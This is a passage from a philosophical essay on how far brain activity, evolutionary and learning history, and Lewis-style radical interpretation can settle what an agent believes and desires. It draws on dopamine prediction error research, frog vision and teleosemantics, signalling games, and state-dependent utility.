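In the tone example, the obvious reading is that juice is worth 1 and the tone is worth nothing in itself. A second reading gives the tone a potential of 0.5 and every other state a potential of 0. The monkey then gets a reward of 0.5 when the tone starts and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when the juice arrives. If no juice comes, the reward is −0.5 when the tone ends. Under this reading, the learned value of the tone is 0.5 instead of 1.

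| Event | Juice is worth 1 and the tone 0 | Tone and juice each supply 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tone starts | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = +1 |
| Juice arrives | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0 |
| No juice | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = −1 |

We could go further and give the tone a potential of 1. Its learned value is then 0, and the reward equals the error at every event. On this reading, a trained monkey enjoys the tone, is indifferent to the juice it expects and dislikes not getting it. The monkey's desires now account for everything we had attributed to a learned prediction.

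The readings also agree throughout learning if we choose the starting values to match. On both, the value changes by the same fraction of the same error after each trial, so the gap between V and V′ never changes. A new tone produces no error on the first trial, so on the second reading the monkey must have begun with a value of −0.5 for the tone, which exactly cancelled the reward the tone supplied.

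This ambiguity is milder than the one Armstrong and Mindermann found. The potentials also cancel over a sequence of events, so a whole trial is worth 1 on both readings if the juice comes and 0 if it doesn't. A machine that chose between complete trials on the monkey's behalf would make the same choices either way. But a machine that counted rewards one moment at a time, or stopped counting before the tone ended, would play tones for the monkey only on the second reading. The readings also differ on whether the monkey likes the tone.

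Some disagreements about rewards show up in behaviour because they concern what a complete sequence is worth. For example, sweetness might be a reward in itself, or it might only carry an unlearned prediction of nourishment. If it is only a prediction, a rat with plenty of experience of a calorie-free sweetener should eventually lose interest in it, because learning would correct the prediction. The potentials are harder to detect because they leave the worth of every complete sequence unchanged.

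To separate the two readings of the tone, we would have to look at the inputs to the dopamine neurons instead of their output. Schultz and colleagues' model has one input for r and another for the change in predicted value. If an experimenter could record the two separately, and the reward input did not respond to the tone, the first reading would be better supported. The second would be better supported if the reward input responded to the tone before any training and kept responding after the juice had lost its appeal. Experimenters can make a reward lose its appeal. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats eat their fill of either food or sucrose solution and then choose between them. Dopamine release quickly fell for the one they had filled up on, and returned to its earlier pattern when the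 rats were hungry again. But they measured only the combined signal, and any change in that signal fits both readings.

Even with separate recordings, we would need a reason to call one of the inputs the reward. Byrnes's division supplies one if we assume that rewards come from circuits that don't learn. Evolution can't have prepared the brain for an arbitrary laboratory tone, so it seems contrived to suppose that the tone has a special reward and a starting value that exactly hides it. The argument is much weaker for a sweet taste or a mother's voice, which evolution could have prepared the brain for. Schultz and colleagues instead treat "reward" as an operational concept, identified by behaviour such as approaching and consuming something, so their r already depends on an observer's judgement about which things the animal finds good.

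### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

So far, we have assumed that all dopamine neurons signal the same error. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked at recordings of dopamine neurons in mice that received one of seven volumes of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. If all the neurons compared the reward with the same average prediction, they would switch from a drop in firing to a burst at about the same volume. Instead, when the mice got 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly more than at rest and 10 fired significantly less. Two neurons in the same mouse could consistently respond in opposite ways to the same volume.

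Dabney and colleagues explain this by supposing that neurons weight good and bad surprises differently. Suppose that a cue leads to a reward of 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, and that a neuron's prediction rises by a+ times each positive error and falls by a− times each negative one. The prediction settles where the two balance:

½ · a+ · (1 − V) = ½ · a− · V, so V = a+ / (a+ + a−)

With equal weights, V is 0.5, the true average. If good surprises count three times as much as bad ones, V is 0.75, and if bad ones count three times as much as good ones, it is 0.25. Together, many such predictions describe the whole range of possible rewards. In a second task, cues signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a drink. Of 31 neurons, 10 responded to the 50% cue in a significantly optimistic way and 9 in a significantly pessimistic way, when chance alone would produce about three. *Distributional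 reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar diversity in part of the frontal cortex of primates.

If Dabney and colleagues are right, there is no single V to label as what the mouse expects. A mouse that gambled on the 50% cue might be overestimating its chances, it might know them and enjoy large drinks more than in proportion to their size, or its planner might give more weight to the optimistic neurons. The neurons' predictions fit all three explanations, and which labels apply depends on how the rest of the brain uses those predictions. We can also still subtract the same potential from every neuron's prediction and adjust the rewards as before without changing any neuron's error.

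### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, reject the prediction error account for the pathway where it had the strongest support, from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens. They propose instead that an animal that receives a reward searches its memory for possible causes. A cue is a good candidate if it came before the reward more often than expected by chance. In their account, dopamine signals whether an event matters enough for its causes to be worth learning.

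The forward and backward probabilities can differ. If juice follows every tone but half of all juice arrives without one, the forward probability is 100% and the backward one is 50%. Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests in which the two theories made different predictions, and reported that the causal account did better in all of them. In one test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sucrose solution at random times, on average 12 seconds apart. On the prediction error account, the first drops should be the most surprising, so the dopamine response to sucrose should fall slightly as the mice get used to the setting, but it rose in every mouse. The response was also larger after a long gap between drops than after a short one, although on the prediction error account a drop that comes sooner should be more surprising.

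A defender of prediction errors could reply that the mice were still learning how good sucrose was. If r grew with experience, the error would grow too. Jeong and colleagues answer that the mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so sucrose must have had a high value from the start. This is reasonable, but it uses the mice's behaviour to settle what they desired before using the dopamine recordings to test a theory of learning.

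Jeong and colleagues also admit that the rival prediction error theory can be saved in another way. The value V belongs to a state, and a theorist has to assume how the animal divides its experience into states. Because this choice is unlimited, they say, the theory is currently unfalsifiable unless its defenders commit to particular states. These states are close to what we would ordinarily call the animal's beliefs about its situation. So Bennett's problem with behaviour also arises for the dopamine signal, since a theorist can keep almost any account of the signal by changing what the animal is assumed to believe about its situation.

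In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) defend the prediction error account with a particular choice of states. They trained mice on an odour that led to water 75% of the time. They then gave some mice extra water without warning, and others the same amount after a different odour. The mice given unannounced water licked less in response to the first odour, and their dopamine response to it fell sharply. The mice given extra water after the second odour licked as much as before in response to the first, and their dopamine response to it fell much less.

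The error rule can explain the difference between the groups, provided that the interval between trials counts as a state with a value of its own. A simple measure of how far the first odour predicts water can't, because it falls from 0.75 to 0.25 in both groups, and neither can a simple backward measure, which is 0.5 in both. Under the error rule, the response to the odour is the value after it minus the value before it. If the odour is worth 0.75 and free water raises the value of waiting from 0 to 0.3, the response falls from 0.75 to 0.45. The prediction depends heavily on the choice of states. A version in which the mice could time the whole task perfectly predicted much the same fall in both groups, but the real fall was much smaller in the mice that got the announced water. Qian and colleagues also trained artificial neural networks with the error rule, and the networks developed states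 much like those in the best hand-designed version, which makes the researchers' choice of states look much less tailored to the data.

The dispute continues. In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng and Jeong (2024) found that the causal model fitted similar experiments in rats better than a standard reinforcement learning model. In answer to Qian and colleagues, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) argues that mice may treat two odours that both precede water as alike. Water that follows either odour would then protect the link between odours in general and water, while water that arrives without an odour would weaken it.

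Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory, which ran the eleven tests, has since studied how the time between rewards affects the speed of learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) paired a tone with sucrose about once a minute for some mice and about once every ten minutes for others. The first group needed about 94 pairings to learn and the second about 9, so both took roughly an hour and a half of training. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after about 36 pairings in the first group and 3.6 in the second. In standard versions of the prediction error theory, the researcher sets the speed of learning, so these versions can accommodate the result but don't predict it. The causal account does predict it, because on that account each reward triggers the learning. This seems to me the best evidence for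 the causal account so far.

If the causal account is right, the equation with potentials no longer describes dopamine, but the line between values and learning is no clearer. Jeong and colleagues also start from some events that are innately meaningful, and other events become meaningful by causing them. The meaningful events include punishments, and Burke and colleagues found the same rule for the speed of learning when a tone predicted a shock. We can therefore know that an event is meaningful in this sense without knowing whether the animal wants it or dreads it.

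### Errors about movements and neutral cues

Dopamine also seems to help animals learn things unrelated to reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine release in rats while one neutral cue came to predict another. Release tracked the rats' errors in predicting these cues, as well as their later errors in predicting reward. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers switched on dopamine neurons while rats were learning what followed what. The rats learned to associate the cues with the events that came next, but the cues didn't become valuable to them. We would ordinarily describe this learning as a change in the rats' beliefs.

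*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) describes a third kind of signal. Mice learned to go left or right depending on whether a sound was mostly high or mostly low. In the ventral striatum, dopamine behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recording, and hardly responded to reward. This response shrank as the mice learned and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the usual sound, although the movement was the same. Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that this signal measures how unexpected an action is in a given situation. If a mouse goes left after a low sound 90% of the time, going left after that sound produces an error of only 0.1.

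Artificial stimulation in the tail of the striatum made the mice more likely to repeat whatever movement they had just made after that sound, but the same stimulation in the ventral striatum did not. So the brain seems to have a system that strengthens habits through repetition, whether or not the action was rewarded. If this is why the woman carries her umbrella on driving days, the dopamine in this part of her brain is not evidence that she likes carrying it.

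The arithmetic of this signal allows the mistake, however. For the action an animal takes, the error is 1 minus the strength with which the animal predicted it. An animal that got a reward of 1 for whatever it did would have the same error. This is the greedy reading of the umbrella agent, on which she values doing exactly what she does. Greenstreet and colleagues call the signal value-free because it didn't change when a reward was larger or smaller than the mice expected. That is a good reason, but it depends on the premise that an animal's values concern the outcomes of its actions, which a greedy reader would reject.

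Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, argue that a burst of dopamine directly drives an animal's response to a cue, as well as changing the cue's learned value. The usual assumption is that dopamine affects the response only by changing that value. If they are right, the same burst both corrects what the animal has learned and helps produce what it does next, so an interpreter would have to count it as part of the planner too.

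## A frog snapping at a fly

What a burst of dopamine does now may not settle whether it belongs with an animal's beliefs, its values or its planner. Some philosophers look to the past instead, arguing that a state's meaning depends on what evolution or learning selected it to do. This approach is called teleosemantics. For example, a brain state might be about flies because it helped ancestral animals by occurring when flies were there.

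The favourite test case for these theories is a signal in a frog's eye.

### The bug perceiver

For *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from fibres in a frog's optic nerve while they moved objects in front of it. One type of fibre responded best to a small dark object that entered its part of the frog's view and moved in jerks. It didn't respond to the straight edge of a larger object or to a change in the general lighting. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across a colour photograph of grass and flowers, but not when they waved the photograph alone or with the object fixed to it. The researchers were tempted to call such fibres "bug perceivers".

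A frog will starve among motionless food, but it will leap at anything that is the size of an insect and moves like one. Suppose it snaps at a black bead on a thread. If a signal means whatever causes it, then the signal that makes the frog snap means beads as well as flies, and the frog was right, though most of us would say it made a mistake. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, simple causal theories like this one leave no room for error.

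Functions leave room for error, because a part can have a function that it fails to perform, even most of the time. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives the example of the eyeblink reflex, which may close the eye uselessly many times for every time it keeps something out. The frog's signal might likewise have the function of detecting flies even if it often responds to beads.

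Fred Dretske held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, but he found that this doesn't always settle what the state represents. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them down towards low-oxygen mud, where they thrive. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. They have misrepresented their surroundings if the magnets' function is to indicate low-oxygen mud, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske thought both descriptions of the function were plausible.

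Millikan decides such cases by looking at the mechanism that uses the signal. The frog's prey-catching system helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so for Millikan the signal means frog food, and the frog was wrong about the bead. Karen Neander looks instead at the mechanism that produces the signal. A frog's visual system can't detect whether something is nutritious, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to nutritious things. On Neander's account the signal means something small, dark and moving, and the frog was right about the bead. It would be wrong if, for example, brain damage made it snap at an experimenter's hand. David Papineau thinks the signal has no definite meaning if the frog has no separate beliefs and desires.

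Jerry Fodor objected that selection can't favor one such meaning over another. If flies and small dark moving things always went together in the frog's habitat, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. A heart always thumps when it pumps, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so only the pumping is its function.

This reply rules out side effects, but it doesn't settle the frog's case, because both properties helped the frog feed. It got something nutritious by detecting something small, dark and moving. Millikan and Neander each have a rule for picking one link in this causal chain, but for different reasons. Neander wanted meanings that suit the scientific explanation of vision. Carolyn Price, whose theory resembles Millikan's, wants meanings that make an animal's behaviour reasonable. Evolutionary history therefore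 leaves a few candidate meanings, and the choice among them depends on what we want the meaning to explain.

### "Fly there" or "snap"

These answers concern what the signal is about, but we still have to ask whether it is more like a belief that a fly is there or a desire to catch one. Millikan uses function to answer this too. A state is directive, as desires are, if its function is to guide the systems that use it into bringing about what it represents. A state is descriptive, as beliefs are, if the systems that use it can do their job in the normal way only when what it represents is already the case. In Millikan's example, the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help satisfy a desire to keep off the rain only if there is an umbrella in the closet.

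Many simple signals fit both definitions. When a hen finds food, she gives a call whose function is to bring her chicks to it, so the call is a command to come and eat. But it feeds the chicks only if there is food, so it is also a report that food is there. Millikan calls such states pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, and counts the honeybee's dance among them. The frog's signal seems to be another, since it feeds the frog only if there is prey and only by making the frog snap. Millikan thinks that these states are more primitive than beliefs and desires, because separate reports and commands are useful only to an animal that can combine them.

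The frog's signal counts as both a report and a command under one test for separating the two roles. The test applies when an animal benefits from a state's correlation with some condition. The state is a command if the benefit arises because the state causes the condition, and a report if the animal benefits even though something else causes it. This works well for the belief about the closet, because believing an umbrella is there doesn't put one there. But the frog's signal correlates with flies, which it doesn't cause, and with snaps, which it does, and the frog benefits from both correlations.

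Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if teleosemantics treats simple states as both descriptive and directive, its core principles imply that every representation is both. The theory could not then distinguish beliefs from desires, even in a person.

One way to resist this conclusion is to set a stricter test for what counts as a command. Ward (2026) proposes that a state is directive only if it helps to bring about an outcome in a way that doesn't depend on any particular behaviour. The frog's signal seems to fail this test, because it only triggers a snap. The umbrella woman's wish to stay dry passes if the same state also makes her wait under a shelter or buy a raincoat. Ward's test implies that directive states are much rarer than philosophers have usually assumed.

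### A game with two signals

The philosopher David Lewis devised a game in 1969 that isolates the problem. A sender sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. A receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses one of two acts, and each act suits a different state. *Communication and Representation* (2020) extends the model to signalling within organisms, so we can treat the frog's eye as the sender and its muscles as the receiver. The frog is equally likely to face a fly or a heron, and it can snap or dive. Snapping at the fly and diving from the heron are each worth 1 to both players, and the other two outcomes are worth 0.

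The players have two signals, A and B. These are the average payoffs for each combination of rules:

| | A: snap, B: dive | A: dive, B: snap | Always snap | Always dive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fly: A, heron: B** | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| **Fly: B, heron: A** | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| **Always A** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| **Always B** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two combinations earn the maximum payoff of 1, and in both, either player would do worse by changing its rule alone. In the top-left combination, we can read A as the report "there is a fly" and B as "there is a heron", or A as the command "snap" and B as "dive". The eye sends A exactly when there is a fly, and the frog snaps exactly when the eye sends A. The payoffs depend only on which act meets which state, so they are the same on both readings. If the eye sends A when the frog faces a heron, and the frog snaps, the payoff is 0 whether we call A a false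 report or a bad command.

The history is also the same on both readings. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen 2025) describes a model of learning in which the sender has an urn for each state, holding one ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, holding one ball for each act. The players choose what to do by drawing balls at random. After a success, each puts back the ball it drew and adds another of the same kind. If the eye drew A for a fly and the muscles drew "snap", the eye will send A for the next fly with a probability of two thirds instead of one half. With repetition, the players can learn one of the two best combinations. *Evolutionary explanations of indicatives and imperatives* (Huttegger 2007) reports that a population playing this game almost surely evolves one of the two if the states are equally likely.

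In both processes, success depends on matching acts to states. A biologist who knew every success and failure in every generation of frogs would have no more reason to call A a report than a command.

### Who has to deliberate

Lewis suggested that a signal is a report if the receiver must work out what to do, and a command if the sender has already worked it out and the receiver only has to act. Huttegger applies this to animal calls. When vervet monkeys hear the alarm call for snakes, they stand on two legs and look around, and then have to decide what to do. When they hear the call for leopards, they usually run straight up a tree. California ground squirrels have one call for birds of prey and another for predators on the ground, but they use the bird call for a ground predator that is already close, and the ground call for a bird that is still far off. The two calls make better sense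 as "run" and "there is a predator about" than as names for kinds of predator.

Huttegger then lets each player also choose whether to deliberate. In one state, the players earn 1 only if the sender deliberates and the receiver acts at once. In the other, they earn 1 only if the sender signals at once and the receiver deliberates. When both play perfectly, the signal sent in the first state is a command and the signal sent in the second is a report.

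Kevin Zollman objected in 2011 that each signal in this game still corresponds to exactly one state and one act. A report should carry full information about the world without fixing what the listener does, and a command should do the opposite. To separate the two, Zollman proposed a game with two receivers who need to do different things. Suppose a coach wants Ann to run left and Ben to run right when the ball goes left, and the reverse when it goes right. The coach can do this with either of two codes.

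| | Reporting code | Commanding code |
|---|---|---|
| Ball goes left | Both hear "red" | Ann hears "red", Ben hears "blue" |
| Ball goes right | Both hear "blue" | Ann hears "blue", Ben hears "red" |
| Response to "red" | Ann runs left, Ben runs right | Whoever hears it runs left |
| What "red" shows by itself | Where the ball is | Which way the listener will run |

Ann and Ben run the same way under both codes, so a spectator has to hear the coach's words to find out which one the coach uses. Looking inside does distinguish reports from commands here, if we accept Zollman's account of the difference. Suppose a cell in the umbrella woman's brain fires when the sky is grey, and connects to one circuit that fetches the umbrella and another that brings in the washing. The same signal leads to different acts in different circuits, so it resembles the reporting code. A cell that sends her hand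 to the cupboard, whether because the sky is grey or because a colleague has asked for the umbrella, resembles the commanding code.

The evidence here, however, comes from present wiring, not history. Lewis's criterion also depends on where one player ends and the other begins. Huttegger counts any mechanism as deliberating if it processes information and eventually produces an output, and accepts that how directly a signal relates to the world or to behaviour is a matter of degree. A long chain of processing connects the woman's eye to her hand. A signal near the eye is clearly more like a report, and one near the hand more like a command. For a signal halfway along, the label depends on how much of the processing on each side we count as deliberation.

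### A taste for sweets

Selection history does more to determine what a desire is for. Papineau defines the content of a desire as the effect for which selection favoured it, and derives the content of beliefs from that. If a desire for food sends someone to the fridge, the belief guiding them is that the fridge contains food, because that must be true for the trip to satisfy the desire.

Papineau's definition offers an answer to the sign-flipped reading of the umbrella woman, on which she wants to get soaked. Selection presumably favoured the state that makes people shelter from cold rain because it kept them warm and dry. It can't have favoured the state for getting people soaked, because the state didn't do that. So on this definition, she wants to stay dry. The definition also helps with the days when she drives from one garage to another. If she learned to take the umbrella because it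 kept her dry on walking days, then taking it on driving days is like blinking when nothing is near the eye.

A defender of the reversed reading could explain the same history by saying that selection favoured people who combined a wish to be soaked with a perverse planner, because the two together kept them dry. No fossil or genetic evidence would refute this. Papineau's definition excludes it by assuming that a desire's content is whatever the desire helped to produce. This is a structural assumption, like Armstrong's, but it is better motivated than most because it belongs to a general theory of how any physical state could be about something.

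A more serious difficulty is that people don't seem to want what selection favoured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone might want sex and not babies, although the babies may be what mattered for fitness. Paul Pietroski illustrates the problem with imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation lets some of them see red, which they enjoy, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state means that there are fewer snorf this way, and has nothing to do with red. Pietroski replies that if we planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them.

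Millikan accepts this consequence, and Price defends it, arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing a sunrise. But a machine that acted on this account might remove the snorf, flatten the hill and treat the kimu as satisfied.

Many teleosemantic theories allow selection by learning as well as by evolution, and the two give different results. Evolution presumably gave humans a taste for sweets because sweet food supplied energy. If the taste is therefore a desire for energy, a diet drink doesn't satisfy it. Learning works within one life, by strengthening whatever brought a reward. If a woman keeps buying sweet drinks because she has enjoyed the flavour, learning selected the habit for the flavour, and a diet drink gives her what she wants. If she came to rely on them during long runs, learning selected the habit for the energy, and a diet drink doesn't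 give her what she wants. Two people with the same inherited taste could therefore want different things, which seems right.

Learning can also account for desires that evolution never favoured, such as the desire to smoke. Millikan argues that even an entirely new desire, such as a desire to climb Everest backwards, can take its function from the mechanisms that form desires. In the same way, a chameleon's colour pattern is for hiding even if no chameleon has had that pattern before, because hiding is the function of the mechanism that produced it.

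Neither evolutionary history nor learning history gives us a list of what a person values. According to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, someone can learn the evolutionary explanation for a liking for sweet food and still be just as motivated to eat it. Some theorists count only recent selection, which explains why a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying. On their view, if a taste for sweets stopped helping people survive, it might lose its function, and with it its content, even if people kept eating sweets. An account based on learning stays closer to what people pursue, but it counts a smoker's craving as a desire like any other, whether or not she would rather be rid of it.

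### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles produced an exact physical copy of him. The copy, now known as Swampman, would talk like Davidson and fool his friends. But it would have no ancestors or childhood, so neither evolution nor learning would have selected any of its parts for anything. On a teleosemantic theory, Swampman has no beliefs or desires.

Dretske replied by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembles a replica of his old Toyota Tercel, perfect except that the needle of its fuel gauge doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed this gauge to measure fuel, so it isn't failing to do anything, though we are tempted to call it broken. Our habit of seeing purposes in well-organised things may mislead us about Swampman too. Millikan and Neander argued that intuitions about Swampman aren't evidence. Water is H₂O, and a different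 liquid that looked and tasted the same would not be water. If having a history is likewise part of what a desire is, a state without one isn't a desire, however similar it looks.

These are reasonable replies about what the word "desire" refers to. They help less if we imagine a swamp copy of the umbrella woman shivering in the rain and reaching into the cupboard exactly as the original does. Many philosophers think that conscious experience depends only on the present state of the brain. If they are right, it would seem to the copy that she was cold, and it is hard to see how it could if her states were about nothing.

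The copy might acquire desires over time. If learning itself counts as selection, her umbrella habit could gain a function after a few rainy mornings. But on Millikan's account, learned functions depend on a learning mechanism that evolved, so the copy would never acquire learned functions, because her mechanism didn't evolve.

According to teleosemantics, the physical facts that decide between labels are facts about the past, so the woman's present brain underdetermines her desires without making them indeterminate. To identify them, a scientist would have to know why her ancestors' traits spread and what rewarded her as a child, and most of that evidence is gone. The scientist would also have to decide which link in each causal chain counts and whether evolution or learning has priority, and might still end up with a set of desires that the woman wouldn't recognise as her own.

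## Lewis's Karl: beliefs and desires from the physical facts

David Lewis wanted a theory that stated the principles for getting from facts about both a person's present brain and their history to facts about their mind.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we want to know what a man called Karl believes, desires and means by his words. We know nothing about Karl as a person, but we know everything about him as a physical system, including the mass and charge of every particle in him, all his movements, his whole physical history, and what would have happened to him under other conditions. We therefore have white-box knowledge of Karl's brain and every counterfactual that Chalmers could require.

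Lewis asked how the physical facts *determine* Karl's beliefs and desires, not how to study people. He assumed that if those facts don't settle what Karl wants, nothing does. If the physical facts and the right principles allowed two answers, Karl's desires would be indeterminate, not merely hidden from us.

### Six principles

Lewis took his principles from the everyday theory that people use to understand each other. He excluded scientific discoveries because he thought a theory built on them would be about something other than belief.

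| Principle | What an interpretation of Karl should do |
|---|---|
| Charity | Give him the beliefs and desires that, in our opinion, he ought to have after a life like his |
| Rationalization | Give him beliefs and desires that make what he does a good choice |
| Truthfulness | Treat him as trying to say things only when they are true, and as expecting the same of others |
| Generativity | Assign meanings to his sentences by a finite and fairly simple set of rules |
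| Manifestation | Let his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say |
| Triangle | Give him the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Lewis preferred to settle Karl's beliefs and desires before his language, using only Charity and Rationalization. Charity allows Karl's beliefs and desires to differ from ours. If his evidence was misleading, we should attribute to him the errors we would have made in his place, and his upbringing may have given him a taste for raw eel.

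These two principles exclude the three silly readings of the woman with the umbrella. On the sign-flipped reading, she does whatever serves her desires worst, which Rationalization forbids. Rationalization allows the indifferent reading, because if nothing matters to her, taking the umbrella is as good as anything else. It also allows the greedy reading, on which she wants to do exactly what she does. Charity excludes both, since people who have felt cold rain usually mind it, and hardly anyone has a basic desire to do whatever they happen to be doing.

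The principles conflict over how to interpret the days when she drives from one garage to another. Rationalization supports the interpretation that she likes having the umbrella with her. Charity supports the interpretation that she carries it out of habit, because most of us would see no value in an umbrella in a garage. Lewis accepted that when no interpretation satisfies every principle, different compromises can leave someone's desires indeterminate. He suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example.

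There may be less conflict here than it seems. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott argues that many philosophers have misread Lewis as saying that the best interpretation makes a person as rational as possible. In Elliott's account, the everyday theory describes people as only roughly rational. If it also describes them as having habits, it is consistent with an ordinary woman carrying a useless umbrella.

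Lewis refused to accept that two interpretations could both satisfy every principle *perfectly* and still disagree about Karl's beliefs and desires. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, the proof would show that we hadn't yet found all the principles. This response is reasonable if we are still working out what we mean by "desire", because people discover what they mean by a word by considering awkward cases. But it also means no example could count against his claim, and whoever supplies the missing principle will choose it because it gives the answer they already favoured.

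In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis decided that he had been wrong to interpret Karl without considering other people. He compared Karl to a Texas Instruments calculator. In calculators of that model, a certain electrical state amounts to having a certain number in register 17. If the state has different effects in a defective calculator, we still say that its register holds that number. Similarly, a brain state might be Karl's desire for fame because of what it does in most humans, even if it does something else in him.

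This makes the inside of the brain matter, since two people who behave alike could be in different states. But it requires the same states to occur in different people. Lewis admitted that people's hardware might differ so much that Karl is the only member of his kind. Lobsters' circuits differ considerably from one animal to the next even though they produce the same rhythm, which suggests that this could happen.

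### Tea in the rain

Charity and Rationalization still leave some freedom, even if Karl is perfectly rational. Suppose that someone promises him a cup of tea tomorrow, and he can have the promise apply if the day is sunny or if it rains. He doesn't mind which. Here are two interpretations:

| | Sun | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| **Sunny reading:** probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Value of tea | 1 | 4 |
| Probability × value | 0.8 | 0.8 |
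| **Even-odds reading:** probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of tea | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Probability × value | 0.8 | 0.8 |

On the sunny reading, Karl expects sun and especially enjoys tea when it rains. On the even-odds reading, he thinks sun and rain are equally likely and likes tea equally in both.

We can do the same for any set of choices. The expected utility of an act a is the sum, over every state s that the world might be in, of the state's probability times the act's value in that state:

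EU(a) = Σ p(s) u(a, s)

Choose a positive weight w(s) for each state, so that the new probabilities w(s)p(s) add up to 1. Multiply each probability by its weight and divide every value in that state by the same weight:

Σ [w(s) p(s)] × [u(a, s) / w(s)] = Σ p(s) u(a, s)

The weights cancel, so the expected utility of every act stays the same and Karl makes the same choices. In the example, the weights are 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for sun and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for rain.

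Karl would also make the same choice on both readings after new evidence. Suppose that dark clouds appear on 80% of rainy mornings and 20% of sunny ones, and Karl sees them. On the sunny reading, his probability of sun falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so the promise of tea if it rains is now worth 2 and the promise of tea if it is sunny is worth 0.5. On the even-odds reading, his probability of sun falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the promises are worth 1.28 and 0.32. The rain promise is worth four times as much on both readings, so Karl takes it. Elliott emphasises that, on Lewis's later theory, an interpretation must fit what Karl would do after any course of evidence, which excludes many interpretations but not this pair.

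The choice of reading matters to anyone who knows more about the weather than Karl does. Suppose a machine with a reliable forecast of an 80% chance of sun chooses a promise for him. On the sunny reading, both promises are worth 0.8. On the even-odds reading, tea if it is sunny is worth 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 and tea if it rains is worth 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32, so the machine should choose the first promise.

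Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. The usual way to measure someone's beliefs is to offer bets, which works only if the prize is worth the same whatever happens. An observer who assumed this about tea would conclude that Karl thinks sun and rain equally likely. Suppose he is also indifferent between one scoop of ice cream if it is sunny and four scoops if it rains. A second observer, who assumed that every scoop is worth the same in any weather, would conclude that the same man thinks sun four times as likely as rain.

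Jean Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. For example, we would like to know whether Karl would rather be drinking tea in the sun or in the rain. Nobody can offer him a choice of weather, but he could tell us his preference. If he says that it will probably be sunny and that tea is much nicer in the rain, the even-odds reading can be right only if he is lying, mistaken about himself or using words oddly. That is a strong reason to prefer the sunny reading for someone who talks, but it relies on the principle of Truthfulness.

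Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, identify a closely related problem in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis drew on. Even if Karl's preferences satisfy the theory's axioms, they determine only products of probability and value. An interpreter may therefore be unable to tell which of two things Karl thinks more likely. Leonard Savage's theory gives a unique probability, but it assumes that people have preferences about acts with the same result in every state. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that one such act would have to give the same result whether a meteorite kills everyone or humanity lasts another 200,000 years.

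Elliott replies that Lewis never expected preferences to determine beliefs on their own, because Charity also ties beliefs to evidence. If Karl has lived for forty years in a place where it rains one day in five, Charity favours the sunny reading. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that before applying Charity we would have to know how Karl understood his evidence and what he expected beforehand. Elliott thinks we can work out all these things together. This seems right about the weather, because forty years of it would outweigh almost any starting opinion. It is less convincing about whether Karl's new marriage will last, because he has little experience of it and his starting opinion matters a lot.

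### Cells that follow the odds and the juice

A monkey can't tell us what it expects, but we can record from its brain. In *Neural correlates of decision variables in parietal cortex*, Platt and Glimcher (1999) recorded from single neurons in a part of the cortex that helps turn what a monkey sees into eye movements. The monkey looked at a central light while two others came on, one at a position for which the neuron was most active. The central light then turned red or green to show which of the two the monkey had to look at to get a drop of juice.

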